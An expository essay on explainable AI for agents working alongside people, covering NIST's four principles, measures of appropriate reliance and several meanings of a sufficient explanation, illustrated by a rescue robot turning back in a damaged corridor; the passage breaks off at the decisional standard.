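# Explainable AI for agents that work alongside people: what counts as a sufficient explanation

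## Agents as teammates and the four principles of explainable AI

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to give people usable reasons for what an AI system does. It developed largely around systems that return a single judgement. For example, a bank's system denies a loan application, and the applicant wants to know why. SHAP and LIME, two of the field's most common methods, suit that situation. Each takes one prediction and scores the input features, such as income or years at the current address, by how much they contributed to it.

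An autonomous agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without needing approval for each step. Some agents now work in human-AI teams, in which people and agents share a goal and depend on each other's work. When an agent does something its human partner did not expect, the partner must decide, sometimes within seconds, whether to leave it alone, step in, or take over the task. An explanation can help with that decision, but how much it must contain to be helpful is far from settled.

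### From advice to action

When an AI system only advises, a bad suggestion does no damage until a person acts on it. Programming tools now do more than advise. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes early assistants that waited for a programmer to paste in code and then offered a suggestion. Newer ones search a whole codebase, plan a change, edit many files and run the result on the programmer's own machine.

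Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, put the difference formally. A system that only predicts is a fixed mapping $y = f(x)$, and an explanation concerns one input $x$ and one output $y$. An agent's behaviour is a trajectory:

$$\tau = \big((s_t, a_t, o_t)_{t=0}^{T-1},\; s_T\big)$$

At each step $t$, the agent is in some internal state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and observes a result $o_t$. The cycle repeats until the run ends in state $s_T$. Success or failure depends on the whole trajectory. The useful question is why the agent took this action now, given the alternatives, and knowing which input features drove the output helps little in answering it. An answer requires knowing at least which actions were available and what state the agent was in.

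Their experiments suggest that this change matters in practice. On an ordinary classification task, the older feature-scoring methods gave stable rankings (a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean identical rankings). On two benchmarks for language-model agents, the same methods could identify kinds of behaviour associated with success on average, but could not reliably show which constraint the agent had broken in a particular failed run. Checking the logs of each run against a checklist worked better. For instance, inconsistent tracking of the situation was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. A language model did the checking, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain.

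Because the tasks run in sequence, a small misjudgement early in a plan can also cascade through every later task that depends on it, as Zhu and colleagues point out. By the time the person notices something odd, the cause may lie many steps back, and some of the steps in between are irreversible. A programmer can restore a deleted file if there is a backup, but a robot that has put its weight on a weak floor can't undo that step. An explanation that comes after the action can still improve the next mission, but it can't help with the current one.

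The partners also depend on each other. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, counts an AI system as a teammate if it takes on its own role and responsibilities and can work interdependently with the other members. The committee adds that a teammate need not resemble a human (people and dogs make good teams), and that calling a system a teammate does not mean people give up control over it.

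Interdependent teams can fail to coordinate even when every message is clear. The committee describes work by Demir, McNeese and Cooke in which a synthetic agent was one of three crew members controlling a remotely piloted aircraft. The agent communicated in restricted English but failed to anticipate what its human teammates would need to know, so they had to ask, which delayed their work on targets. The people also gradually adopted the agent's habits until coordination broke down across the whole team, whereas the same flaw in an adviser would only have been annoying.

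### A robot turns back

Suppose a robot and a rescuer are searching one floor of a building damaged by an earthquake. The robot is to clear the east corridor while the rescuer checks the rooms by the stairwell, and the rescuer will follow once the corridor is clear. Halfway along the corridor, the robot turns back.

The rescuer expected it to clear that corridor and now has to do something. The trouble is that very different causes produce the same turn:

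- The robot's sensors picked up a crack in the floor.
- Its battery fell to the reserve it needs for the trip out.
- Dust covered its camera.
- Another team reported the corridor as searched.
- The robot's software estimated that the rescuer could not manage the stairwell alone (some agents do compute such estimates, known as artificial trust).

If the robot is staying out because the floor is cracked, the rescuer should stay out too. If its battery is low, the corridor may be safe and somebody should walk it, perhaps at once, because there could be a person at the far end. If the problem is dust, somebody needs to wipe it off. The rescuer cannot tell which of these is the reason by watching the robot.

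### Explanation, transparency, trust, reliance and trustworthiness

People use these five words loosely, and much confusion in the research comes from that.

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an explanation as the evidence, support or reasoning that accompanies what a system did or the process behind it.

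Transparency, in its narrow sense, is disclosure of what the agent is doing, believes or intends, without the reasons for it. "Returning, east corridor not searched" is transparency. Adding "because the floor moved under the front wheels" makes it an explanation. The National Academies committee, however, treats transparency as the wider term and divides it into a real-time display of the system's actions and a backward-looking account of its reasons. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the institute's risk management framework, transparency covers "what happened", explainability covers "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability covers "why" and what the decision means to the user. The narrow sense is more useful for teams because an agent can disclose its actions without explaining them. The robot could send its position, speed and heading ten times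 a second, and the rescuer would still not know why it turned.

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, still uses a close variant of this definition.

Reliance is a behaviour: following the agent, accepting its output, or leaving a task to it. Lee and See distinguish it from trust using a chain from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often don't. An operator may trust an automatic system and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on. A rescuer who distrusts the robot may still leave the corridor to it when nobody else is free. So a rise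 in reported trust is poor evidence that reliance has changed, and no evidence that it has changed for the better.

People can rely on automation too much or too little, and Lee and See give examples of both. When the automated navigation of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Appropriate reliance means relying on the agent when it is right and not when it is wrong, which is harder to measure than it sounds.

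Trustworthiness is a property of the agent, not of the person judging it. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) finds that philosophy and psychology agree on this distinction, and adds that both trust and trustworthiness depend on the task. The robot may deserve trust on dry concrete but not in smoke. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that good behaviour alone cannot establish that an AI system is trustworthy, because the knowledge and reasoning behind its decisions also matter. For example, a robot that turns back from a weak floor because it mistook a shadow for a wall has done the right thing, but people should not rely on it to do so again.

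### The four principles

NIST released a draft of the Phillips report for public comment, held a workshop on it in January 2021 and published the final text that September. The principles concern only systems that somebody intends or requires to be explainable, since the authors accept that not every AI system needs to explain itself. In brief:

1. **Explanation.** The system "delivers or contains accompanying evidence or reason(s)" for its outputs, its processes or both.
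2. **Meaningful.** The explanations are "understandable to the intended consumer(s)".
3. **Explanation accuracy.** An explanation "correctly reflects the reason for generating the output", or accurately reflects the system's process.
4. **Knowledge limits.** The system "only operates under conditions for which it was designed", and only once it "reaches sufficient confidence in its output".

The four principles apply to agents as well as to the classifiers and recommenders that make up most of the report's worked examples. Phillips and colleagues define a system's output as the outcome from a task *or the action taken* in performing it, and they write that the output of automated driving could be the navigation itself. By that definition, the robot's turn in the corridor is an output, and the principles cover it as fully as they cover a refused loan. "Process" also has a broad meaning that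 includes the system's design, workflow, documentation and underlying data, so an explanation may concern this particular turn or how the robot plans routes in general.

The explanation principle requires only that an explanation exist. Phillips and colleagues state that it is independent of whether the explanation is correct, informative or intelligible. A line in the robot's log reading "route replanned, code 14" satisfies it, and so would a false reason. The other three principles are used to assess the explanation.

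Code 14 does not meet the standard of meaningfulness for the rescuer, though it may be exactly what the robot's engineer wants. "Floor ahead may not hold" would meet it. Phillips and colleagues also note that people tend to find it easier to understand why a system did something than why it did not do something else. That is a difficulty here, because the rescuer will naturally want to know why the robot did *not* clear the corridor.

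Explanation accuracy means that the stated reason for a decision is the real one. If the robot turned back because its battery was low but its screen reads "floor unsafe", the explanation is inaccurate, even if turning back was sensible. This is separate from decision accuracy, which means that the system's judgement was right. If the robot mistakes a puddle for a hole, reports "hole detected" and turns back, its decision is wrong but its explanation is accurate. The explanation is also useful, because the rescuer can look at the puddle and send the robot in again. Testing explanation accuracy is a separate research problem.

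The report describes two kinds of knowledge limit, using the example of a program that identifies birds. An image may be outside the program's domain, such as a picture of an apple, or it may show a bird too blurred for the program to identify with enough confidence. For the robot, a flooded corridor might be outside its domain, while a dusty camera might make its confidence too low. In either case, the robot should identify the limit and tell the rescuer that it cannot assess the corridor. If it retreats without saying so, the rescuer could mistake the retreat for a judgment about the floor.

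This last principle fits an agent less well than the others do. The bird program can withhold its answer without consequence, but a robot halfway down a corridor has no neutral option, because stopping, going on and turning back are all actions, and any of them may be wrong. The report is also slightly inconsistent. It presents knowledge limits as a property of explanations, along with meaningfulness and accuracy, yet the text of the principle governs when a system may operate. The two readings are nearly the same for a classifier, but for an agent they create separate duties to stop and to tell somebody.

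Phillips and colleagues hold that the principles get their strength from being met together, and the corridor example gives this some support. A clear but false reason may well be worse than code 14, because the rescuer would act on it.

The report also finds that people don't meet the same four principles very well. People readily give reasons for their decisions, but they often make those reasons up afterward. In studies of choice blindness, participants explained choices they had never made. A human partner who turned back from the corridor might therefore give a fluent but mistaken account of why. This makes "as good as a human colleague" a weaker standard of explanation accuracy than it sounds. The report acknowledges that people disagree about whether machines should have to do better.

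### What the NIST report leaves open

The four principles set no threshold for a sufficient explanation. Where they use the word "sufficient", it describes the system's confidence in its output, and the report gives no figure for that either. The authors meant the principles as a starting point for measurement, and they expected needs to vary too much between audiences for a single metric. That seems right, but it leaves the robot's designer unable to tell from the report whether "floor ahead may not hold" is a sufficient explanation. The 2023 framework does not help either, since it leaves metrics and threshold values for trustworthiness to human judgement.

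Phillips and colleagues also state that the principles "do not pertain to the system's usage during deployment". The principles describe properties of a system and its explanations, so they don't cover what a rescuer does on hearing an explanation in noisy, dangerous conditions. A robot could satisfy all four principles and its partner could still rely on it at the wrong moments. Phillips and colleagues also left the knowledge limits principle out of their review of evaluation methods because they found so little work on evaluating it.

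Accuracy can also conflict with intelligibility. A full account of how the system reached its output may be useless to most of the people who receive it, while a short one that everybody understands will leave things out. The report's example is a US National Weather Service alert that reads "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" "Take Action!" is the alert, and "Tornado Warning" is the only explanation. It gives no reason for the warning, so it would score badly for accuracy on some metrics. Phillips and colleagues still think the brevity is appropriate, because a wide audience has to understand the message and act quickly. They add that a little more information might help with people who have stopped responding after too many false alarms.

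It is a good example, but it makes short explanations seem more adequate than they often are. Nearly everyone who hears a tornado warning should take shelter, whatever the meteorology behind it. In the corridor, the right response depends on the reason, so "Corridor not cleared: take action!" would be just as brief but almost worthless. The example also does not distinguish leaving out detail from being false. "Floor unsafe" leaves out the sensor readings, which the rescuer does not need in the moment. But if the true cause was the battery, the explanation is false and may keep the rescuer away from someone who needs help.

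The report sorts explanations by how much exchange they allow. A declarative explanation is a fixed statement that the user cannot query, a one-way interaction lets the user put questions to the system, and a two-way interaction resembles a conversation, in which the machine can also ask for details or propose a different question. The report said in 2021 that, to its authors' knowledge, two-way interactions "do not yet exist". That statement is now out of date, because conversational language models are commonplace. A robot that carries one can take the rescuer's question, ask which part of the corridor matters most, and answer a follow-up. *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2024), by Kong, Xing and colleagues, surveys the use of such models to generate explanations. Kong and colleagues wanted people to convey their own intentions to the machine as well as hear its reasons.

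NIST has not revisited the principles. Its web page, *AI Research* (2020), still lists the September 2021 text as the final version and carries a notice that NIST no longer updates the page. NIST's newer *AI Agent Standards Initiative* covers "agents capable of autonomous actions", but it concentrates on security and on getting agents to work with one another's systems.

Conversation makes the meaningful principle much easier to satisfy but helps less with explanation accuracy. The language model that talks to the rescuer may not be the component that planned the route. Even when one model does both, Chaduvula and colleagues warn that the reasoning an agent reports can differ from what caused its behaviour. They recommend checking each stated intention against the log of what the agent did, which a rescuer in a stairwell cannot do.

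## Appropriate reliance: what it is and how it is measured

The NIST principles do not cover what a rescuer does with an explanation, so judging that requires a measure of behaviour. The usual criterion is appropriate reliance, which means relying on the agent when it is right and not when it is wrong. Researchers measure this in quite different ways, and some of their measures can improve while people get worse at telling good advice from bad.

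### From calibrated trust to appropriate reliance

Much of the vocabulary comes from Lee and See, who took the terms "misuse" and "disuse" from earlier work by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is relying on automation when it can't do the job, as the crew of the *Royal Majesty* did, and disuse is rejecting automation that can, as operators did in the paper mills. Lee and See describe how appropriate reliance fails rather than defining it outright, and they trace many of the failures to trust that doesn't match what the machine can do.

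They break that fit into calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts the automation and how capable it is. *The more you know* (Kraus, 2019) credits this idea to Muir's work in 1987. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. If the robot finds nearly every crack in one building but half of them in the next, and the rescuer's trust barely changes, resolution is poor. Specificity can be functional (trusting the robot's maps but not its judgement of floors) or temporal (trusting it less while its camera is dusty and more once the camera is clean). A rescuer could have the right amount of trust on average and still trust the robot at the wrong times.

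*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) describes another line of work, which defined appropriate reliance by its results. In an example from Wang and colleagues (2008), the automation is right 99% of the time and the human 50%, so it is appropriate to always rely on the automation. This means accepting the 1% of answers that are wrong, and a case-by-case definition counts each of those acceptances as overreliance. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) combine both ideas in a definition whose two parts can conflict: people should rely on a system when it outperforms a human, and should ideally reject every wrong answer it gives.

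### Trust, satisfaction, agreement and accuracy

Questionnaires are the easiest measure of reliance to collect, and their answers are somewhat related to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI system also tended to follow its advice more often, with a correlation of 0.425. Self-reported reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they did so, leaving most of it unexplained. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists other reasons to rely on a system, including saving time, reducing workload and avoiding risk.

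Even a perfect measure of trust would not show whether people rely on an AI appropriately. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow both its good and its bad advice. Measuring satisfaction would not show whether reliance is appropriate either, since a rescuer may enjoy working with a robot that gives clear, friendly but false reasons.

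Behavioural measures also have problems. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews 22 experiments. Sixteen reported the accuracy of people's final answers, eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer. Agreement and switching rates rise when people follow the AI's advice, whether the advice is good or bad. Accuracy can be high because people chose well when to follow the AI, or because they followed a very good system without thinking.

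Ten of the 22 experiments took what the review calls the traditional view, which measures reliance using only the AI's advice and the person's final answer. Following wrong advice counts as overreliance and rejecting right advice counts as underreliance. Without knowing what the person would have answered alone, researchers can't tell whether someone who gives the same right answer as the AI weighed its advice carefully or ignored it.

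### Two ratios

Schemmer and colleagues deal with this by asking for an answer first. The person decides alone, sees the AI's advice and then decides again. They then calculate two ratios from the cases where the person and the AI disagreed and one of them was right:

$$\text{Relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the person switches to the right answer}}{\text{cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right}}$$

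$$\text{Relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the person keeps the right answer}}{\text{cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong}}$$

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a person who scores 1 on both has taken all the useful advice and none of the harmful advice. Schemmer and colleagues do not expect anyone to achieve this in practice, because some AI errors are random and leave nothing for a person to notice. Ten of the reviewed experiments follow their approach.

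The ratios leave out every case where the person's first answer matched the AI's. If the person then keeps that answer, there is no way to tell whom they relied on. If they abandon it after the AI has confirmed it, "reliance" is probably the wrong word. Leaving these cases out is reasonable, but it excludes those where both the person and the AI are wrong, which can be dangerous. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. Two of the reviewed experiments use a third approach, the dominance view, which keeps all the combinations and measures whether the AI's influence helped or harmed.

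### One hundred choices

Suppose a person judges from pictures whether each of 100 damaged floors is safe, then sees an AI's judgement and gives a final answer. Alone, the person would get 60 right and the AI would get 80 right. The person does the task once without explanations of the AI's judgements and once with them, using an equivalent set of pictures. In both rounds, the person keeps any answer that the AI agrees with.

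| Person's first answer | AI's advice | Cases | Right in the end, no explanations | Right in the end, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 24 | 27 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **78** | **79** |

The number of correct answers rises by one. Relative AI reliance rises from 24/30 (0.8) to 27/30 (0.9), but relative self-reliance falls from 4/10 (0.4) to 2/10 (0.2), so the person is now half as likely to keep a correct answer when the AI is wrong.

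The explanations mostly made the person more compliant. When the person and the AI disagreed, the person used to follow the AI in 80% of the cases where it was right and 60% of those where it was wrong. With explanations, the figures are 90% and 80%. The gap between them, a rough measure of how well the person tells good advice from bad, has halved. Accuracy still rose because the AI was right in three out of four disagreements, so following it more often helped overall. The same change in the two ratios would have led to two fewer right answers if the AI had been right in only 20 of the 40 disagreements, which could happen overnight if an aftershock made it less reliable.

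It also matters which errors the explanations remove and which they add. Here they remove three and add two, so the person gets one more answer right. If the added errors are weak floors that the person now calls safe, and the removed ones are sound floors that the person used to call weak, the extra right answer doesn't make up for the added danger. The explanations do net harm if an added error is more than one and a half times as harmful as a removed one.

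The pattern also appears in published results. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), example-based explanations raised relative AI reliance compared with feature-based ones, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. A single combined score can hide these opposite effects. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised measured appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points, with no evidence that people had become better at telling correct advice from incorrect.

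Schemmer and colleagues say that how high the two ratios should be depends on the task. Where performance is the aim, they count reliance as appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either alone. If the cases of agreement stay unchanged, the team beats the AI only when the person saves more answers by rejecting wrong advice than they lose by rejecting correct advice. In the example, the person saves four and loses six without explanations, and saves two and loses three with them. Both rounds therefore fall short of the 80 that the AI scores alone. The test is demanding, and slightly odd in that a person who sensibly follows a far better system every time also fails it, because the team only equals the AI.

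### What a rational user could have achieved

The person in the example could reasonably object to a low self-reliance score if nothing in the ten pictures, or in what the AI displayed, gave any sign that its advice was wrong. The score would then be low because the person lacked information that nobody supplied.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) develop this objection into a theory. They argue that the usual definition can even be wrong about whether people rely on the AI too much or too little, as the example shows. Without explanations, the person ends up with the AI's wrong answer in 16 cases and rejects its right answer in six, so by the usual definition overreliance is the bigger problem. Yet the person would have scored higher, 80 instead of 78, by following the AI every time.

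Their remedy starts by separating how much a person relies from how well. The reliance level is the probability of choosing the AI's answer when the two disagree:

$$\gamma = \Pr[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}]$$

Here $a$ is the final choice, $y^{AI}$ the AI's answer and $y^{H}$ the person's own. Guo and colleagues imagine a rational user who knows how often each party is right in each kind of situation, sees everything the real person sees, and picks the answer with the higher expected payoff. That user's average score is the benchmark, $R$. The baseline, $R_\varnothing$, is the score from always following the better of the two parties, which is 80 in the example. The appropriate level of reliance is the rational user's level.

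That level depends on the information available. If the pictures and the AI's display reveal which of the 40 disagreements the AI got wrong, the rational user follows it in the other 30 and scores 90. If they reveal nothing, the rational user follows it in all 40 and scores 80. The real person followed it in 30 without explanations and 35 with them. So 35 is too many by the first standard and too few by the second, and we cannot tell from the 100 results alone which standard applies. The results do show that the person's doubts were a poor guide, since the AI was right in six of the ten disagreements in which the person held firm without explanations.

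Guo and colleagues divide the shortfall from the benchmark into two parts. Let $B$ be the person's actual score, and $R^m$ the best score a rational user could reach while following the AI exactly as often as the person did. Then:

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{R - R_\varnothing}, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{R - R_\varnothing}$$

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. In the full-information version of the example, the person without explanations has no reliance loss, since 30 is exactly the right number, so the whole shortfall of 12 answers is discrimination loss. This person needs a way to spot bad advice, and a warning to trust the AI less would not help. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021)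 on law-school admission questions. People relied on the AI somewhat too much, but most of the loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions.

A later paper asks what an explanation could add for the rational user. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that it adds nothing if the user already has the AI's answer and all the inputs that went into it. An explanation computed from those inputs can only repackage them. To expect explanations to help is therefore to assume that real people miss something in the information in front of them, which is surely true, but it makes the size of what they miss the thing to measure. Guo and colleagues propose three quantities:

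- The theoretic value is the most that anyone could gain on the task by using the available information, compared with knowing only the general odds.
- The human-complementary value is the part of that gain which people's unaided decisions don't already capture.
- The behavioural value is how much people's results change when they get the explanation. In the example it is one answer in a hundred.

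A small behavioural value means little without the other two, because there may have been almost nothing to gain. This is a better standard than a fixed target for the ratios, but it is harder to apply because researchers need a known right answer for every case, a payoff for every outcome and enough data to estimate what each kind of evidence implies. The 2024 framework also limits the final decision to the person's answer or the AI's. The two ratios are still worth reporting because they are easy to calculate and show which way behaviour moved.

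### When the agent acts

Calculating the two ratios, or the reliance level in the 2024 framework, requires knowing what the person would have decided alone. Twenty of the 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* established this by asking people for an answer before showing them the advice. The rescuer in the corridor had no such answer, because the question of whether the robot should turn back at that spot arose only after it had turned.

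Asking people for their own answer first would also change the behaviour under study. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people who have already tried a task may rely less on wrong advice and may stick to their first answer. They suggest building a statistical model of how people decide without AI and using its predictions in place of a first answer. For the robot, that might mean showing recorded runs to other rescuers and noting where each would have taken the controls. This would only approximate what a rescuer would do alone, and probably poorly if the rescuer is tired and holding a radio.

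Reliance on an agent also takes more forms than accepting or rejecting an answer. Ibrahim and colleagues' definition of overreliance includes delegating a task that the person should have kept. Lee and See treat reliance as switching automation on or off to keep their discussion manageable, but they acknowledge that in practice it is often a matter of degree. The rescuer can leave the corridor entirely to the robot, glance at its camera feed every minute, stop it, or drive it by hand. A rescuer who checks the feed less often is relying on the robot more, but an experiment that records only interventions won't capture this difference. A rescuer who never intervenes may have judged correctly that the robot was doing well, or may not have been watching.

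There is also no obvious number of cases to divide by. The *Royal Majesty* crew's failure to intervene could count as one mistake, or as one for every time somebody walked past the display. Timing matters too, because the right decision to take over can still come too late. Once the rescuer takes over, nobody finds out whether the robot would have succeeded on its own, unless the experiment runs in a simulator that can replay the moment without the intervention.

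The rational-user standard is easier to apply here than the ratios, since it requires only a set of possible actions, their payoffs and what the person could have known. Suppose stepping in delays the team by two minutes, and leaving a real mistake alone delays it by twenty. The rescuer should step in whenever the chance of a mistake, given everything visible at the time, is above one in ten. If the chance is 15%, stepping in is the right policy, even though the robot will have been right about 17 times in 20. A measure based only on outcomes would count those 17 interventions as underreliance.

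An explanation is useful here if it moves that estimate across the threshold when it should. It can also give the rescuer new information, because the rescuer can't see the robot's sensor readings. Even a perfectly rational rescuer would learn something from being told "The floor moved under the front wheels." The 2025 proof rules out this advantage for the ideal adviser's client, who can already see all of the AI's inputs.

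## Five meanings of a sufficient explanation

"The floor moved under the front wheels" gives the rescuer new information, but whether it is sufficient depends on the explanation's purpose. Researchers apply at least five standards of sufficiency, often without saying which. An explanation can count as sufficient because it logically determines the action, answers the question the person has in mind, gives them a picture of the situation, leads them to the right choice, or lets someone affected by the action contest it. An explanation that meets one of these standards can easily fail another.

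The differences are easier to see in a simplified version of the corridor example. Suppose the robot's rule is to turn back if its smoke reading exceeds 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1, or if its battery is under 20%. Halfway along, the smoke reading is 0.9 and the battery is at 50%, so the robot turns back.

### Facts that fix the action

Under the logical standard, an explanation is sufficient if the facts it cites would have produced the same action whatever else had been different. The smoke reading of 0.9 is sufficient by itself, because the robot turns back at that reading whatever its battery level. Citing only the 50% battery reading is not sufficient, because the action still depends on the smoke.

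Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, call such a set of facts a sufficient reason. Other researchers call it an abductive explanation. Let $f$ be the robot's rule, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ its readings and $f(x)$ the action it takes. A set $S$ of readings is a sufficient reason if

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } x'_i = x_i \text{ for all } i \in S,$$

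and if no smaller set inside $S$ has the same property. Without that last condition, as *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) points out, the complete list of readings would always qualify.

A sufficient set of conditions from which nothing can be removed is not always the shortest one, a distinction that *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) makes precise. Suppose the rule also sends the robot back if the floor moves while it is carrying a load, and that this happened too. "Smoke" is then a sufficient reason, and so is "floor moving, robot loaded", which can't be shortened because neither condition is enough alone. Smoke is the shorter explanation, but a rescuer with breathing apparatus and a heavy pack would much rather know about the floor.

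Darwiche and Hirth give the example of Greg, whom a college admits because he passed the entrance exam and has either applied before or worked. Passing the exam is part of every sufficient reason for his admission, so it is necessary, meaning that changing it alone would change the decision. If the robot's battery had been at 10% in the same smoke, either the battery reading or the smoke reading would have been sufficient to keep it out, and neither would have been necessary. A rescuer told only about the smoke might wait for it to clear, then find that the robot still won't go in.

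A sufficient reason also need not be the cause of the action. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe (2026), in *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems*, borrow an example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first, so her throw is the actual cause of the breakage, but either throw is a sufficient reason for it. Likewise, if the robot's software checks the battery first and turns the robot round at 10% before reading the smoke sensor, the smoke is still a sufficient reason for the turn, even though it played no part in it. So meeting the logical standard does not guarantee explanation accuracy.

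The facts that determine an agent's action may also come long before it. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) made a first attempt to extend the definition to sequences of decisions, in which each action affects the inputs to later ones. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe describe a program that shares a resource between two users and permanently locks the second user out once the first makes a request. That single request is a sufficient reason for every later refusal. Similarly, a detour in the robot's second minute could guarantee that its battery would run low in the ninth.

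A strict guarantee often asks too much of a complicated system. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, accept a rule $A$ that is true of the present case if, when it holds, the output nearly always stays the same:

$$\Pr[f(z) = f(x) \mid A(z)] \geq \tau$$

Here $z$ ranges over situations similar to $x$, and they set $\tau$ at 0.95. In one of their examples, the words "not" and "bad" in a sentence virtually guarantee that a language program will rate it as positive. Among the rules that qualify, they prefer the one that applies most widely. For the robot, "smoke above 0.6" is not a sufficient reason in the strict sense, because the robot would go on at 0.65 if its battery were good. But if the robot turns back in 97% of the situations with smoke above 0.6, the rule qualifies as an anchor. *On Computing Relevant Features for Explaining NBCs* (2022) notes that the strict definition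 is the special case in which the probability is 1.

Whether a reason is sufficient depends on which situations one counts. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) examines definitions that count only combinations of facts that can occur together. Suppose the robot also logs the temperature, and in this building a temperature above 60°C always comes with dense smoke. Under these definitions, "above 60°C" is a sufficient reason for turning back, even though the robot's rule doesn't use temperature.

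Finding these sets can also be very hard. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) prove that there is in general no feasible way to decide whether a small set of inputs fixes an output with a given probability, or even to approximate the smallest such set. These results describe worst cases, and a rule with two conditions is easy to analyse. But a robot that steers by a large neural network may not find its shortest sufficient reason before the rescuer has to move.

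### An answer to the question in mind

None of this takes any account of who is asking. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen treated an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and argued that the question has no definite meaning until we know the alternatives it sets aside. "Why did the robot turn back?" might mean:

- Why didn't it go on? The smoke was above its limit.
- Why didn't it wait for the smoke to thin? The heat would have damaged its camera.
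- Why didn't it turn back at the door, where there was already some smoke? The reading there was only 0.5.

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) reached a similar view after surveying more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences. People ask contrastive questions about why one thing happened rather than another, and Miller calls the alternative the foil. They expect to hear one or two causes, not all of them, and they find causes more satisfying than probabilities. A good explainer also takes into account what the listener already believes. *Explainable AI* (2017) traces the contrastive view to work by Hilton, among others. It also cites Lipton's argument, which should encourage engineers, that a contrastive question is often easier to answer than a plain one because the answer need only cover the difference between the two cases.

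Miller also treats explanation as a kind of conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice held that cooperative speakers try to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to say as much as the listener needs and no more. By this conversational standard, an explanation is sufficient if it accounts for the contrast the person has in mind and adds nothing needless. Needless details can mislead, because listeners assume that a speaker mentions things for a reason. If the robot reports "smoke 0.9, battery 50%", the rescuer may reasonably conclude that the battery affected its decision. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) aims for a similar balance when explaining agents that learn by trial and error. Its explanations are "minimally complete" because a list of every cause could overwhelm the listener.

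Contrastive explanation also has a formal version, defined as a smallest set of facts that, if they could change, would allow a different outcome. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) connects this to the logical standard by describing how every contrastive explanation includes at least one fact from each sufficient reason. With smoke at 0.9 and the battery at 10%, the contrastive explanation is therefore both readings together. A rescuer waiting for the smoke to clear needs to know this, because clearer air alone would not change the decision. A decision may have many explanations of either kind, though, and which one to show a user remains an open problem.

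The formal version also considers any different outcome, but the rescuer probably has a particular one in mind and may not mention it. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), which is about agents that plan, deals with this by allowing the foil to be any plan that fits the person's picture of the robot. The explanation then changes that picture. If the rescuer thinks the robot can see through smoke, "smoke 0.9" explains nothing until they learn that the robot can't.

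The conversational standard is weak because people can ask the wrong question. A rescuer who wants to know why the robot didn't wait may ask about its camera, get a perfect answer, and never learn that the floor is giving way.

### A picture of the situation

The situational standard is based on what a teammate needs to know, whether or not they ask. *Mediating Explainer for Human Autonomy Teaming* (Padmanabhan Poti and Stanton, 2024) draws on a model in which people should be able to perceive what an autonomous system is doing, comprehend its reasons and their implications, and project its next steps. In the corridor, the system might report, "Twelve metres in, far half not searched. Smoke too thick for the camera. Back at the stairs in two minutes." Only the second sentence explains why it turned back.

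One could test this by interrupting the rescuer to ask where the robot is, what it has left undone, and where it will be in two minutes. A rescuer could be satisfied with the answer to their own question and still get all three wrong.

### The choice a better-informed person would make

Under the decisional standard, an explanation is sufficient when it leads the person to the choice they would make if they were better informed. What the explanation must include depends on the stakes of that choice.

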